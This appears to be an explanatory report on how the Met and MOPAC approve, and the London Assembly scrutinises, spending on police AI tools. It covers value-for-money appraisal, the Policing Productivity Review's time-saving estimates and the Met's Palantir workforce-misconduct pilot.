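# The London Assembly committee's November 2026 letter on the value for money of police AI tools

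## Who spends, approves and scrutinises police money in London

In November 2026 the London Assembly's Budget and Performance Committee wrote a letter about how the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) evaluates the value for money of AI tools. Local Government Lawyer reported that in late May 2026 the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) published around 30 tender notices for more than £300 million of technology, including AI-assisted video searching, and in the same month MOPAC refused the Met a £50 million contract with the US data firm Palantir.

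Value for money here means achieving the intended result at a reasonable cost, compared with the alternatives. The Met, which polices all of London except the City of London, spends the money. MOPAC sets the Met's budget and approves its larger contracts. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, is accountable for MOPAC, and the London Assembly scrutinises the Mayor. Londoners elect the Assembly's 25 members at the same time as the Mayor, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

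### MOPAC and the duty to check value for money

MOPAC has staff, but in law it is an office that one person holds. The *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011*, which abolished the Metropolitan Police Authority, gives that office to the Mayor of London for the length of the mayoral term. Most other police forces in England and Wales answer to an elected police and crime commissioner, and MOPAC describes the Mayor as London's equivalent.

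The Mayor does little of this work personally. Under MOPAC's *Scheme of Consent and Delegation* (2016), the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime exercises every function that the law allows the Mayor to delegate. The Mayor keeps a few functions, such as issuing the Police and Crime Plan and recommending to the Home Secretary who should be Commissioner, the head of the Met. Contracts are not among these, so they go to the Deputy Mayor. Kaya Comer-Schwartz has held that post since October 2024, according to MOPAC's *Annual Governance Statement* (2025).

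The Commissioner, not MOPAC, has direction and control of the force and its civilian staff. But under the Act's *Schedule 4, Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, the Commissioner may enter into contracts only with MOPAC's consent. MOPAC is also the Met's legal contracting body and holds its assets and liabilities, so it is liable if a purchase goes wrong.

Under section 35 of the 2011 Act, the Commissioner "must secure that good value for money is obtained", both personally and by everyone under the Commissioner's command. Section 3 requires MOPAC to hold the Commissioner to account for complying with that duty. MOPAC also has a broader duty to secure that the force is "efficient and effective".

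Section 35 is two sentences long and doesn't define good value or set a test for it, so MOPAC has to decide what evidence it will accept from the Met. A committee might therefore reasonably ask how MOPAC evaluates AI tools, as well as whether the tools are any good. Under section 36, the Commissioner must give MOPAC the information on policing matters that it requires, in whatever form it specifies. MOPAC therefore has the legal power to demand figures on what a tool costs and what it achieves, though the Met may never have collected them.

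### The £500,000 threshold

A Deputy Mayor could not sign off every purchase of a force this size. MOPAC's scheme of delegation sorts the decisions that the Met may take alone from those that need MOPAC's approval, on the principle that people should decide things at the lowest level that still works. For most spending the dividing line is £500,000. The Met's purchases divide as follows:

| Step | Below £500,000 | £500,000 and above |
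|---|---|---|
| Approving the business case | The Met's finance director | The Deputy Mayor |
| Going out to tender | The Met's procurement director | The Deputy Mayor |
| Awarding the contract | The Met's procurement director | The Met's procurement director, unless the Deputy Mayor calls the award in |
| Ending the contract early | The Met's procurement director | The Deputy Mayor |

Calling in an award means taking over a decision that the Met would otherwise have made. The Deputy Mayor's ordinary control comes earlier, when she approves the business case and then the procurement strategy, which covers the criteria for choosing a supplier and any departure from the usual buying rules. Once she has agreed to those, the Met can normally choose the supplier itself. The arrangement only works if the Met brings its plans to her before it has settled on a supplier, and whether it did so was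 disputed in the Palantir case.

She also approves some smaller purchases. Exemptions from the contract rules need her approval if they are worth £100,000 or more. More important for AI, she decides on spending of any size that is novel, contentious or of significant public interest. A first trial of facial recognition or of software that profiles staff could plausibly be all three. But the scheme has no test for novelty. It also bars the Met from putting contracts "felt to be of an exceptional nature" out to tender alone, whatever their value, and the official who wants to buy is presumably the first to judge whether a contract is exceptional.

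If a contract was originally worth £500,000 or more, the Deputy Mayor must approve any unforeseen extension or variation that adds more than 10% to its value or runs for more than 12 months. A contract that began at £450,000 would be exempt from this rule however much it grew, although a new business case for £500,000 or more would still have to go to her. A cheap pilot can therefore get well under way before MOPAC formally decides on it.

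MOPAC last revised the scheme in October 2016 and recorded that the change did not materially alter it, so the £500,000 threshold is at least a decade old. Inflation has since tightened the rule, because the same equipment now costs more and is more likely to exceed the threshold. A £50 million contract is a hundred times the threshold, so the Met clearly could not approve it alone.

The threshold also affects scrutiny. MOPAC publishes the decisions of the Mayor and the Deputy Mayor unless they are exempt. For decisions made at lower levels, the scheme calls for a written record but includes no commitment to publish it. An Assembly member may therefore have to learn of a £300,000 AI tool some other way before asking about it.

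### What the Assembly can and cannot do

Under the London Assembly's rules, its committees may summon witnesses and documents, investigate, and publish reports (London Assembly, 2025). They may also require financial information from a "functional body", the legal term for the large organisations under the Mayor, including MOPAC.

A witness summoned under the Greater London Authority Act 1999 provisions on *Attendance of witnesses and production of documents* gets at least two weeks' notice. Anyone who then fails to appear without a reasonable excuse commits an offence punishable by a fine or up to three months in prison. Withholding a document is an offence with the same penalty. The London Assembly announced that its Budget and Performance Committee had used the power to summon against a Mayor for the first time over the 2023-24 budget.

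The power has limits that bear on AI contracts. Staff of a functional body need not disclose advice they gave the Mayor, and MOPAC's staff have similar protection for their advice to MOPAC. The 1999 Act covers firms that have had a contract with the Greater London Authority itself within the previous eight years. Its wording seems to exclude a supplier whose only contract is for the police, so a committee that wanted to question such a firm would probably have to rely on it accepting an invitation.

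Committees usually scrutinise without issuing a summons. They hold a hearing, publish a letter with recommendations and ask for a reply. Outside London, the panels that scrutinise police and crime commissioners can require a written response to their recommendations. Section 33 of the 2011 Act, which covers London, has no equivalent provision. Committees do still receive replies. For example, Khan answered a letter dated 7 November 2025 from the chair of the Budget and Performance Committee, and attached a response to the committee's recommendations.

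The recommendations sometimes work. MOPAC and the Met included headcount figures in their 2026-27 budget submission following a recommendation from the Budget and Performance Committee, according to the London Assembly's quarterly review of its own impact (2026). This is useful because, if the Met claims that software will save staff time, readers need to know how many staff there were to begin with.

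An Assembly committee can comment on a contract but cannot veto a purchase or suspend one while it investigates. MPs on the House of Commons committee for local government once recommended that the Assembly should be able to call in the Mayor's decisions, as councils with elected mayors can, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs urge clarity on “dog's breakfast” of responsibilities of London Assembly*. The Assembly's 2025 rules do not include this power among those they pass to committees. The Police and Crime Committee can, however, veto the Mayor's choice of Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, who approves the contracts, provided the candidate is not an Assembly member.

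The Assembly's binding power over money is its vote on the Mayor's budget, and only the full Assembly can use it. The Deputy Mayor approves a joint budget for MOPAC and the Met and submits it to the Mayor, who combines it with the budgets for transport, fire and other services. The Assembly then considers the combined budget twice. At the first stage, a simple majority can pass amendments and the Mayor must respond to them, as MayorWatch explained when Boris Johnson was Mayor. At the second stage, amendments are binding but need the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

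Amending the budget takes a two-thirds majority, which is 17 votes if all 25 members vote. Nine votes are therefore enough to block an amendment, and Labour, the Mayor's party, has 11 seats. All eight amendments to the 2026-27 budget failed, Enfield Dispatch reported. In the London Assembly's *Call to change Assembly voting threshold* (2014), members said that nobody had ever managed to use the two-thirds power, and asked for a threshold of 60%, or 15 of 25 votes. Even under that rule, the 14 members outside the Labour group would have needed Labour help to amend the 2026-27 budget.

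Even if the Assembly passed an amendment cutting the police budget by the price of an AI system, the Met and MOPAC could still buy the system and save the money elsewhere.

### The two committees

Two Assembly committees were involved in the events around the letter. The Budget and Performance Committee, chaired by Neil Garratt, wrote it. According to opencouncil.network's *Greater London Authority Committees*, this committee examines the Mayor's budget proposals and monitors the spending and performance of all the Mayor's bodies, so it covers buses and the fire service as well as police. The Police and Crime Committee, chaired by Susan Hall, covers only policing.

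The division comes from the 2011 Act, which requires the Assembly to give the job of keeping MOPAC under review to a single committee, the Police and Crime Committee, and to give that committee none of its other functions. The committee reviews the draft Police and Crime Plan and can investigate anything it considers important to policing in London. Under the Act, it must do its work "with a view to supporting the effective exercise" of MOPAC's functions. The Budget and Performance Committee scrutinises MOPAC under the Assembly's general powers over the Mayor's bodies and their finances. A letter about whether AI tools are worth what they cost falls within its remit, while one about whether officers use them fairly would more naturally come from the Police and Crime Committee.

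In practice, scrutiny of policing and scrutiny of police spending overlap. On 1 December 2026, the Police and Crime Committee announced in the London Assembly's *The future of policing with AI* that it would question experts on the Met's use of AI in frontline policing. The committee had already raised financial matters in a July letter to the Deputy Mayor (London Assembly, 2026), which asked how the Met's plans for redeploying staff interacted with other technology contracts. The letter also complained that the Met had gone ahead with earlier "tough choices", such as closing police station front counters, without providing the information needed to scrutinise them.

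The Police and Crime Committee can compel the Deputy Mayor to attend, but it can only request the Commissioner's attendance, and only when it has required the Mayor or Deputy Mayor to attend on the same occasion. The Commissioner is also not on the 1999 Act's list of people whom other committees can summon. The Met does send witnesses. Its interim chief financial officer, Adrian Wight, gave evidence alongside Comer-Schwartz and MOPAC's finance chief before the Assembly wrote to the Mayor in July about police funding and officer numbers (London Assembly, 2026). But the officials whom the Assembly can most readily compel work for MOPAC, and they depend largely on the Met to tell them what an AI tool has done inside the force.

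## How value for money and police productivity were measured before 2026

The 2011 Act doesn't define value for money, but public auditors in the UK have long divided it into economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Economy means paying no more than necessary for inputs such as staff time and software licences. Efficiency is the amount of work done for a given input, and effectiveness is how far that work achieves the purpose of the spending. Software that transcribes police interviews could be cheap and fast but ineffective if prosecutors kept sending the transcripts back because of errors.

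### The steps of an appraisal

The *Green Book* is the Treasury's guidance for officials deciding whether a proposal is worth funding. Applied to an AI tool, its method runs roughly as follows:

1. State the objective and list the options for meeting it, including carrying on as now and any cheaper fix that needs no new technology.
2. Add up what each option would cost over its whole life. For software this includes training, security, cleaning up old data and eventually leaving the supplier, as well as the contract price.
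3. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the tool.
4. Value the benefits over and above the counterfactual, in money where possible, and give less weight to those that arrive later. Before 2026 the standard discount was 3.5% a year after inflation.
5. Allow for risk, including the habit among project sponsors of underestimating costs and overestimating benefits, which the Treasury calls optimism bias.
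6. Once the tool is in use, compare the results with the forecast.

The hardest part of measuring a tool's effect is often estimating what would have happened without it. A fall in the hours that officers spend on case files might come from new software, a change in the rules or fewer cases. A force can separate the software's effect from the others by giving the tool to some teams and not others, and measuring both groups before and after. It has to plan this in advance, because it can't measure afterwards how long the work used to take.

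### Why time saved is not money saved

Most claims for office AI tools are about saving time. Freed time lets the same staff do something else for the same pay, whereas a cashable saving lowers what an organisation spends.

Suppose a force gives 1,000 civilian staff an AI writing assistant that saves each of them 20 minutes a day. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, counts a full-time civilian working year as 221 days of 7.4 hours, or about 1,635 hours. Over a year, the assistant would free about 73,700 hours, the working time of 45 full-time staff. The *Policing Productivity Review* (2023), which the Home Office commissioned, put the cost of a mid-grade member of police staff at about £36,505 a year. At that rate, the freed time would be worth about £1.64 million.

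The payroll, however, hasn't changed. The same 1,000 people draw the same salaries, and the force now has software to pay for as well. If licences cost £400 a head, spending rises by £400,000 a year. It falls only if the force removes posts, or cuts overtime or agency work that it would otherwise have paid for. Counting posts alone, the invented example works out like this:

| Posts removed | Payroll saving a year | Licence cost a year | Effect on spending |
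|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £400,000 | £400,000 more |
| 11 | £402,000 | £400,000 | £2,000 less |
| 20 | £730,000 | £400,000 | £330,000 less |
| 45 | £1,643,000 | £400,000 | £1,243,000 less |

A supplier could therefore say that the tool delivers £1.64 million of benefits while the finance director reports that it has added £400,000 to the budget, and both would be right.

Removing the posts is also harder than it looks in the table. In a team of ten, saving 20 minutes each frees 3 hours 20 minutes a day, which is less than half a post and is spread across ten people. A team would need at least 23 people to free the equivalent of one whole job. The freed time can still be valuable if staff use it to answer more calls, for example, but the force can't then count those hours as a payroll saving as well. If a routine software update would have saved everyone five of those minutes anyway, only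 15 are due to the tool, and the value of the time drops to £1.23 million.

Cash savings are even rarer with police officers. Forces can't make officers redundant, and ministers attach conditions to funding that require forces to keep officer numbers up, according to *Police productivity* (2025), a study by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog. Forces can therefore save only on civilian staff and non-pay costs. If the 1,000 users in the example were constables, the freed time would be worth about £2.2 million, based on the Review's figure of £52,548 for a constable's annual cost, but almost none of it would be cash.

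Official estimates for real tools often put a money value on time saved in this way. The National Audit Office reported a Home Office estimate that AI tools for blurring or muting sensitive material in video and audio could save 11,000 days of work a month across England and Wales, worth about £1.7 million. That is about £155 a day. At the Review's cost for a constable, the same days would be worth £2.6 million a month, so the result depends heavily on whose time the tool saves. Neither saving would reduce police spending unless forces also cut posts or paid hours.

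Claims that a tool saves 20 minutes also depend on how the time was measured. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, questioned a similar figure in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter to the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary. He asked how the government had calculated the "curiously specific" 26 minutes saved per person per day. He presumed that staff had reported the savings themselves and that the figure was an average across the sample, which might not be representative. He also asked which groups or tasks the analysis had left out, and whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of licences, training, cyber security and maintenance. The letter concerned the whole public sector workforce, but the same questions apply to any police tool whose main benefit is saving time.

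### How the Policing Productivity Review reached 38 million hours

The best-known estimate of how much time police forces could save comes from the *Policing Productivity Review*, which the then Home Secretary commissioned in 2022 and the government published on 20 November 2023. The Review team visited every force and made 26 recommendations on matters such as sickness absence, mental health calls, technology and paperwork for prosecutors. The team said the recommendations could together free about 38 million hours of police time, equivalent to another "police officer uplift". The uplift was a national recruitment drive that had added 20,000 officers by March 2023.

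An appendix shows how the team built the total. Grouped by type, its items are:

| Source of hours | Million hours | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading technology to all forces | 15.0 | 64 examples that forces had reported, scaled up nationally |
| Moving officers out of business support and control rooms | 9.4 | Every force matches the few with the lowest share of officers in these posts |
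| Less sickness absence and fewer officers on restricted duties | 6.6 | Weaker forces reach the level of the top quarter for sickness, and the average for restricted duties |
| Cheaper ways of handling burglary and antisocial behaviour | 3.4 | Results from six pilot forces, scaled up to 43 |
| Fewer mental health call-outs and less recording and case-file work | 3.3 | Short surveys and samples of files, scaled up nationally |
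| Total | 37.7 | |

Technology makes up 40% of the total, and its estimate rests on the weakest calculation. The 64 examples together saved the forces that reported them 347,656 hours a year. The police's Chief Scientific Adviser estimated that scaling them nationally would save around 15 million hours, which is almost exactly 347,656 multiplied by 43, the number of forces. That calculation assumes every force could repeat every example's savings in full. But the forces that reported the examples already had those savings, others may have bought similar tools, and two tools can't both save the same minutes. The calculation could also underestimate some savings, since a tool that saved a small rural force 1,000 hours might save the Met many times more. The Review gives no range, so readers can't tell how much these problems affect the estimate.

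The Review's arithmetic is sounder for the hours gained by moving officers between jobs, but those moves would cost money. The Review counted 6,352 officers in business support roles in 2023, up from 3,304 in 2014, and calculated that forces could return 2,886 of them to the front line. It acknowledged that civilian staff would have to replace them. Another 2,415 officers would come from control rooms, which would still need people to answer calls. Filling all those posts would cost more than £190 million a year at the Review's figure for staff pay. This may well be a good use of public money, since civilians cost less than officers, but it would add to police spending unless forces cut something else.

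Some of the remaining items rest on weak data. Surrey Police found that one form added three hours to each case file, and the team multiplied that by 180,000 files to get 540,000 hours. The sickness estimate of 3.2 million hours uses figures on lost hours that the Home Office didn't consider robust enough to publish.

Sources disagree on whether the 38 million hours, one of the most widely quoted numbers in police productivity, is a five-year total or an annual figure. The Review's foreword and conclusion both describe a total over five years, while the government's reply described 38 million hours per year within five years. The appendix supports the annual reading. It converts hours into officers at 1,768 hours each, one officer's working year, to reach the figure of roughly 21,000. Spread over five years, 38 million hours would be the work of only about 4,300 officers. The National Audit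 Office nevertheless repeated the five-year version in 2025, while Garratt's July letter to the Mayor, *Police funding and officer levels* (2026), used the annual one.

When the Review finished its work in September 2024, it raised its estimate of the potential saving to 60 million hours over five years, equal to 30,000 officers and staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech and digital skills key to improving police productivity*. As with the earlier estimate, the comparison with full-time jobs is correct only if the hours are annual.

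The Review said better figures were hard to find because many forces lacked the skills and budget to evaluate their own projects, and often nobody went back to compare the benefits with the original business case. In March 2023 the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, opened an online bank of 46 promising practices, and none was rated "worked". The National Audit Office reported that when the College spoke to 20 forces in 2024, many had no system for capturing the effect of new productivity measures. That finding doesn't support the Review's assumption that forces were more careful with technology. The Review had said that if forces had spent the cost of their extra neighbourhood officers on technology instead, there would have been robust performance management.

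### The government's £234 million and its withdrawal

The government of the day accepted the 38 million hours as a target. In the UK government's *Improving Police Productivity* (2024), published that April, ministers committed an extra £234 million over four years, mostly for technology. The spending included facial recognition, drones, automatic redaction, automated sorting of non-emergency 101 calls and a fund for forces' most promising AI projects. Ministers also announced a Centre for Police Productivity within the College of Policing, which would oversee delivery of the target and set up reporting by each force, so that forces could show the value of what they bought.

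The Review had asked for a survey every six months of how officers and staff spend their time, with all forces taking part. The UK government agreed to repeat the survey and extend it to more forces, but thought twice a year was too much of a burden. The objection was reasonable, since the exercise was meant to free up officers' time, but less frequent surveys also gave fewer chances to check whether that time had been freed.

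The Home Office forecast that the £234 million would produce £500 million of benefits over the four years. The programme received only one year of funding because the Treasury withdrew the money from 2025-26 onwards after the July 2024 general election. The Home Office's budget for productivity technology fell from £105 million to £50 million, according to the National Audit Office. Officials told the auditors that the 2024 response reflected the previous government's views and that the department now had other priorities. The department had acted on parts of the Review but had not tracked overall progress, so nobody can say how many of the 38 million hours forces have freed. The auditors found that the potential benefits had not yet materialised.

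### What the National Audit Office and MPs found

When the National Audit Office (NAO) published its study in November 2025, the Home Office had no agreed definition of police productivity or standard way to measure it. The NAO had already complained in 2015 and 2018 that the department had little data on productivity. The Office for National Statistics published a productivity measure for policing, but it combined the police with immigration services and could not show the productivity of individual forces.

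Police productivity is hard to measure, partly because prevented crimes leave no record and arrests can rise either because officers are working better or because there is more crime. Administrative differences also make even basic comparisons between forces difficult. Most forces use different computer systems, and some have several for staff and finance alone.

The auditors also looked at what earlier savings programmes had achieved. Between 2015-16 and 2019-20 the Home Office spent £373 million on a programme to transform how police used technology and dealt with major threats. It reported £112 million of benefits by the end, against a target of £413 million. It then reported £220 million of efficiency savings for 2020-21 to 2024-25, but could give the auditors supporting details for only £25 million.

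The Home Office explained that it had built the savings into police funding in advance and expected forces to find them while managing their budgets. Such a saving is certainly cashable, because the money has already been taken out of forces' funding. But it doesn't show where the cut fell. A force could have met the target by negotiating a better contract, or by leaving vacancies unfilled and providing a worse service.

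By 2025 the department was aiming for up to £354 million of cashable savings by 2028-29, from sources including shared purchasing, automation and AI. It rated 53% of this as at medium or high risk of not being achieved. The National Audit Office warned that focusing on cash could distract from longer-term productivity gains. A tool that frees officers to investigate more burglaries might be excellent value even if it saved no money, but a finance department that looked only for cash would reject it. A business case therefore needs to state which kind of benefit is expected.

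The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, took up the study within weeks. On 24 November 2025 it questioned the Home Office's permanent secretary and the heads of the College of Policing and its productivity centre (Public Accounts Committee, 2025). The committee published *Increasing police productivity* (2026) on 28 January. When it announced the report, it called for transparent police finances and performance to replace the government's light-touch oversight, and its chair listed inconsistent use and uptake of technology among the problems.

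### The College of Policing's index

The College of Policing was meanwhile developing an index to track how a force's productivity changes from a baseline year. The index covers crime prevention, crime response, and public safety and wellbeing. Such indices generally compare an organisation's weighted output with the resources it uses, and set the baseline year at 100. For example, if a force's weighted output rose by 6% and its resources by 2%, its score would be about 104.

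The weights matter a great deal because someone has to decide how many solved burglaries equal one missing person found safe. The National Audit Office said the College needed to do more to base its choice of variables on evidence. The baseline year also matters. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* pointed out that counting large numbers of trainees as full inputs can make productivity look lower than it is. A force that used a year from the recruitment drive as its baseline might appear to improve simply because its recruits had finished training.

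The index measures each force against its own past, so it doesn't allow straightforward comparison between forces. It is also too coarse to judge a single AI tool. The Met had 32,570 officers and community support officers in March 2026. The 45 full-time equivalents in the invented example would be about 0.14% of that total, and a busy summer of protests could easily hide a change that small. By July 2026 the College was rolling the index out, according to Garratt, whose committee encouraged MOPAC and the Met to engage with it.

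Two other College projects come closer to what a buyer of AI needs. One is a diagnostic tool that lets a force compare its resources and results with those of other forces for burglary, robbery and shoplifting. The College adapted it from a method the Review had piloted, after finding limitations in the original. The other is a framework for managing benefits, which the Home Office commissioned. It is meant to give forces a standard way to quantify the hours an investment saves, so MOPAC could at least ask the Met to count hours the same way for every tool.

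The Met would still need to know how long tasks took beforehand. The main national source is the Home Office's survey of how police spend their time, but the edition published in April 2026 contains no data from the Met. Garratt and his committee urged the force to join the next round or devise its own way of tracking the productivity of neighbourhood policing.

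## The 2026-27 budget and the first workforce-data pilot

The Met began the 2026-27 financial year relying on technology to save staff time. MOPAC had set out the year's budget in a draft in November and a final version in March. AI was an investment that had to pay for itself in the draft, but by the final version it had become one of three ways to close the Met's budget gap.

### The November draft

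The Met had closed a £260 million gap in 2025-26, £95 million of it by cutting its workforce. MOPAC's *Budget submission* (2025), the November draft for 2026-27, assumed £175 million more from the Home Office and kept officer numbers at 31,258 full-time equivalents (FTE). The Met would balance its budget by making more savings, raising more income, and trimming its contingencies and capital programme.

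The draft also proposed up to £30 million for "innovative technology". Examples included predicting crime hotspots, transcribing witness statements, redacting files and searching video. The programme had to recover its full cost within three years through lower staff costs. But MOPAC noted that the Met had supplied only high-level information about what it would buy, and had not yet shown that any of it would produce cashable savings.

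Recovering £30 million in three years means saving £10 million a year. If all of that came from civilian posts, at the Policing Productivity Review's £36,505 each, the Met would have to remove about 274 posts at the start and keep them empty for all three years. The draft held civilian staff numbers steady in 2026-27, so the savings would have had to come in the following two years, which would require removing about 411 posts. Pay has risen since the Review, so the actual numbers are probably somewhat lower.

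The draft also suggested that the Met could reinvest the freed resources in frontline policing, which would leave less to repay the £30 million.

The London Assembly's Budget and Performance Committee wrote to Khan about the draft on 22 December. Its *Letter to the Mayor on the 2026-27 MOPAC Budget* (2025) recommended that he provide updated proposals when they were available.

### How the final budget came to rely on technology

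The government's settlement raised the police grant by £142.7 million, which was £32.2 million less than the draft budget had assumed. In the final budget, MOPAC added £31.2 million of workforce savings, which nearly matched the shortfall.

| | November 2025 draft | March 2026 final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Savings the Met must make in 2026-27 | £90.4 million | £121.6 million |
| New workforce savings within that total | None | £31.2 million |
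| Officer numbers | Held at 31,258 FTE | May fall |
| Spending on innovative technology | Up to £30 million | Up to £30 million |
| Use of any cashable savings from it | To offset its cost | To offset its cost and budget pressures |

Under the March budget, the Met would try to close its gap by continuing to seek more funding and adopting "cutting-edge technology" to become more productive. It would cut services only if those measures fell short.

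The Met now needed technology to save more money, but the evidence for it had barely improved. MOPAC had agreed in principle to saving money this way, but not to any particular purchase. The Met's proposals were still "at a developmental stage", and MOPAC said it would test their affordability and benefits before approving them. The Met had yet to identify £10 million of the workforce savings, and the budget doesn't specify how much of the other £21.2 million would come from technology.

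Matt Jukes, the Met's Deputy Commissioner, described the position more starkly in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (2026), a letter to the Deputy Mayor dated 12 June. He put the gap at £30 million in 2026-27 and £125 million in 2027-28. The first figure is close to the workforce savings the Met must make to balance the March budget. Jukes did not mention that MOPAC forecast the £125 million gap only if the Met failed to make its 2026-27 savings. If it succeeded, the gap would be £35.7 million.

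Jukes wrote that the Met had lost 3,300 FTE posts over the previous two years and had to lose another 1,150 to start 2027-28 at a size it could afford. The new cut is about 2.6% of the 44,324 officers, civilian staff and community support officers in the November draft.

Under the March budget, workforce savings are due to grow from £31.2 million in 2026-27 to £85.4 million the following year, presumably because cutting a post in the autumn saves only a few months' pay in the first year. This helps explain the Met's hurry, since even good software could add little to the 2026-27 savings if it arrived in January 2027.

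### Why the Met turned to Palantir

The Met was confident that it could introduce such technology quickly, largely because of a pilot with a different purpose, finding misconduct among its own officers and staff. In October 2025 a BBC Panorama programme, *Undercover in the Police*, exposed toxic behaviour at Charing Cross police station. The Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, then wrote an open letter to the Mayor and the Home Secretary, promising new ways of using data to spot problem behaviour.

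The Met held the relevant data in separate systems and, according to Jukes, had tried and failed several times to combine it. It was also building its own data platform, which MOPAC's *PCD 1577 Enterprise Data Platform* describes as central to making the Met a "truly data-driven organisation". Jukes said the platform was progressing too slowly and could deliver only part of what the force wanted. Bedfordshire Police, City of London Police and NHS England all recommended Palantir.

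The workforce-data pilot, officially the Culture Standard and Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE), used Palantir's Foundry software, which combines data from separate systems. According to the contract notice, as copied in UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026), the Met wanted to join up its data for professional standards work, produce reports from its back-office data, and test whether the tool could find patterns and automate some analysis.

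### How the tool flags possible misconduct

The Metropolitan Police would not explain how the AI worked beyond saying that it drew on several police systems, according to the BBC News report *Met Police criticised over 'intrusive' use of AI*. But in an April 2026 statement, the force said the pilot looked for warning signs such as persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated misuse of computer systems.

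Some of these signs appear only when the Met combines records. An officer may have permission for a second job, or good reasons for rarely coming into the office. But an officer with a second job who also rarely comes in might be doing one job while being paid for the other. The software links the two facts, and Professional Standards, which handles misconduct in the Met, then decides whether to investigate or offer support.

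The pilot also used information from work devices. In one check of a work phone, Jukes said, AI analysis combined with data from another system established that inappropriate images involved a colleague and that the officers were in an inappropriate relationship.

### The purchase and its price

The Met bought the pilot through G-Cloud 14, a framework of suppliers vetted by central government from which public bodies can buy without a new open competition. Stotles' *Unified Data Platform Phase 1*, another copy of the notice, lists the price as £489,999, which is £10,001 below the Deputy Mayor's approval threshold.

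Khan said he had no role in approving the contract because it fell below the threshold. But software that searches a whole workforce's records for wrongdoing could have gone to the Deputy Mayor as novel or contentious spending. Jukes's timeline shows the Met briefing the Deputy Mayor on the pilot on 16 March, six weeks after the contract began.

The contract originally ran from 1 February to 30 April. Jukes wrote that the Met then extended it from three months to six, within the scheme of delegation, to evaluate performance, usability and operational benefit. In mid-May, however, Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026), in *New fears over spread of Palantir's influence*, reported that it had been extended only to 15 May. The Met refused to tell them whether it had paid any more, calling the matter commercially sensitive.

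Without that answer, nobody outside can work out the pilot's monthly price. If £489,999 bought three months, the pilot cost about £163,000 a month, compared with about £82,000 if it bought six. According to Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*, the Met later agreed to pay £1,959,996 for what Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) described as a 12-month continuation. That is exactly four times the pilot's price, so the monthly rate stayed the same if the pilot lasted three months and doubled if it lasted six.

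A low introductory price can also make a tool look like better value than it will be later. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley reported that in 2023 the UK government's chief commercial officer complained to Palantir about offering services to public bodies at little or no cost to gain a foothold. The Met's pilot was not free, but according to the machine-written summary in Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), Jukes could not give the committee a comparison that would show whether the price included a discount.

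### The results the Met reported

In April the Met announced the results of a week of action by its professional standards teams, using the pilot and other technology:

| Suspected conduct | Officers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption or crime, including sexual assault and fraud | 2 | Arrested |
| Serious corruption or crime, including sexual assault and fraud | 2 | Suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct |
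| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain | 98 | Under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain | About 500 | Sent prevention notices |
| Serious breaches of the hybrid working policy by senior leaders | 42 | Under assessment for misconduct |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 | Under investigation for gross misconduct |
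| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 30 | Sent prevention notices |

These add up to about 686 cases, although the same officer could appear more than once. More than three-quarters ended in prevention notices, and the Met said the 30 notices about Freemasonry related to "suspected but uncorroborated" membership. By mid-May the number of arrests had risen to three. None of the figures is a count of proven misconduct, which could not reasonably be expected after a week.

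Jukes later added that the pilot had uncovered 7,000 anomalies in the Met's systems that "may indicate error or manipulation", roughly one for every six people in the workforce. Jukes did not say how many could be manipulation, such as fraud, and how many could be errors, such as a supervisor typing the wrong date. Correcting wrong dates is useful, but it is worth far less than catching a corrupt officer.

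### What the pilot can show about value

The pilot gives fairly good evidence that Palantir could join up the Met's data quickly. The Met had failed to do this before, but it was acting on the results within three months of the contract starting. It is much harder to tell whether the tool was worth its price, because the Met hasn't published the comparisons needed.

Jukes's letter describes no comparison group. The Met was already removing people by other means, and more than 1,500 had left over the previous three years under its tougher vetting and standards process. It had also upgraded the software that monitors work devices, according to the Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents officers. Some of the April cases might have been found without the tool. For example, identifying senior officers who rarely come in might require little more than attendance records and a spreadsheet.

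The Met could have tested the tool fairly by trying it on some units first and comparing them with others. It could also have run the software on old records and checked whether it flagged officers the force had since dismissed, and how many blameless officers it also flagged. Jukes told the committee that the Met had tested the technology for accuracy and fairness across demographic groups, but Open Council Network reported no results from those tests.

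Jukes also did not say how many flags investigators had confirmed. One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley about receiving a warning for changing shifts on the rostering system. On one of those days, the officer had cancelled birthday leave to sit a work exam. The officer said a basic check would have caught the mistake. The Met had sent around 500 of these notices, but a single anonymous account can't show how common such mistakes were.

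The Met has given no figure for the cost of checking the anomalies. If each of the 7,000 took two hours to resolve, the work would cost about £313,000 at the Review's staff costs. At ten hours each, it would cost £1.56 million, more than three times the price of the pilot. The Met may well have dismissed most of them in minutes, or not looked at them at all, but an evaluation based only on the contract price could miss most of the spending.

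The benefits also differ in kind from those in the budget. Removing a predatory officer protects the public and colleagues, but it doesn't show that similar software would let the Met run its back office with fewer people. The pilot's aim of producing reports from back-office data was more relevant to that question, but Jukes's letter gives no figure for any staff hours the pilot saved.

### What the data protection assessment adds

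Organisations must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) identified gaps in the Met's assessment around surveillance, transparency and staff consultation. MOPAC asked for the assessment and received a redacted version on 28 April, two days before the pilot was originally due to end.

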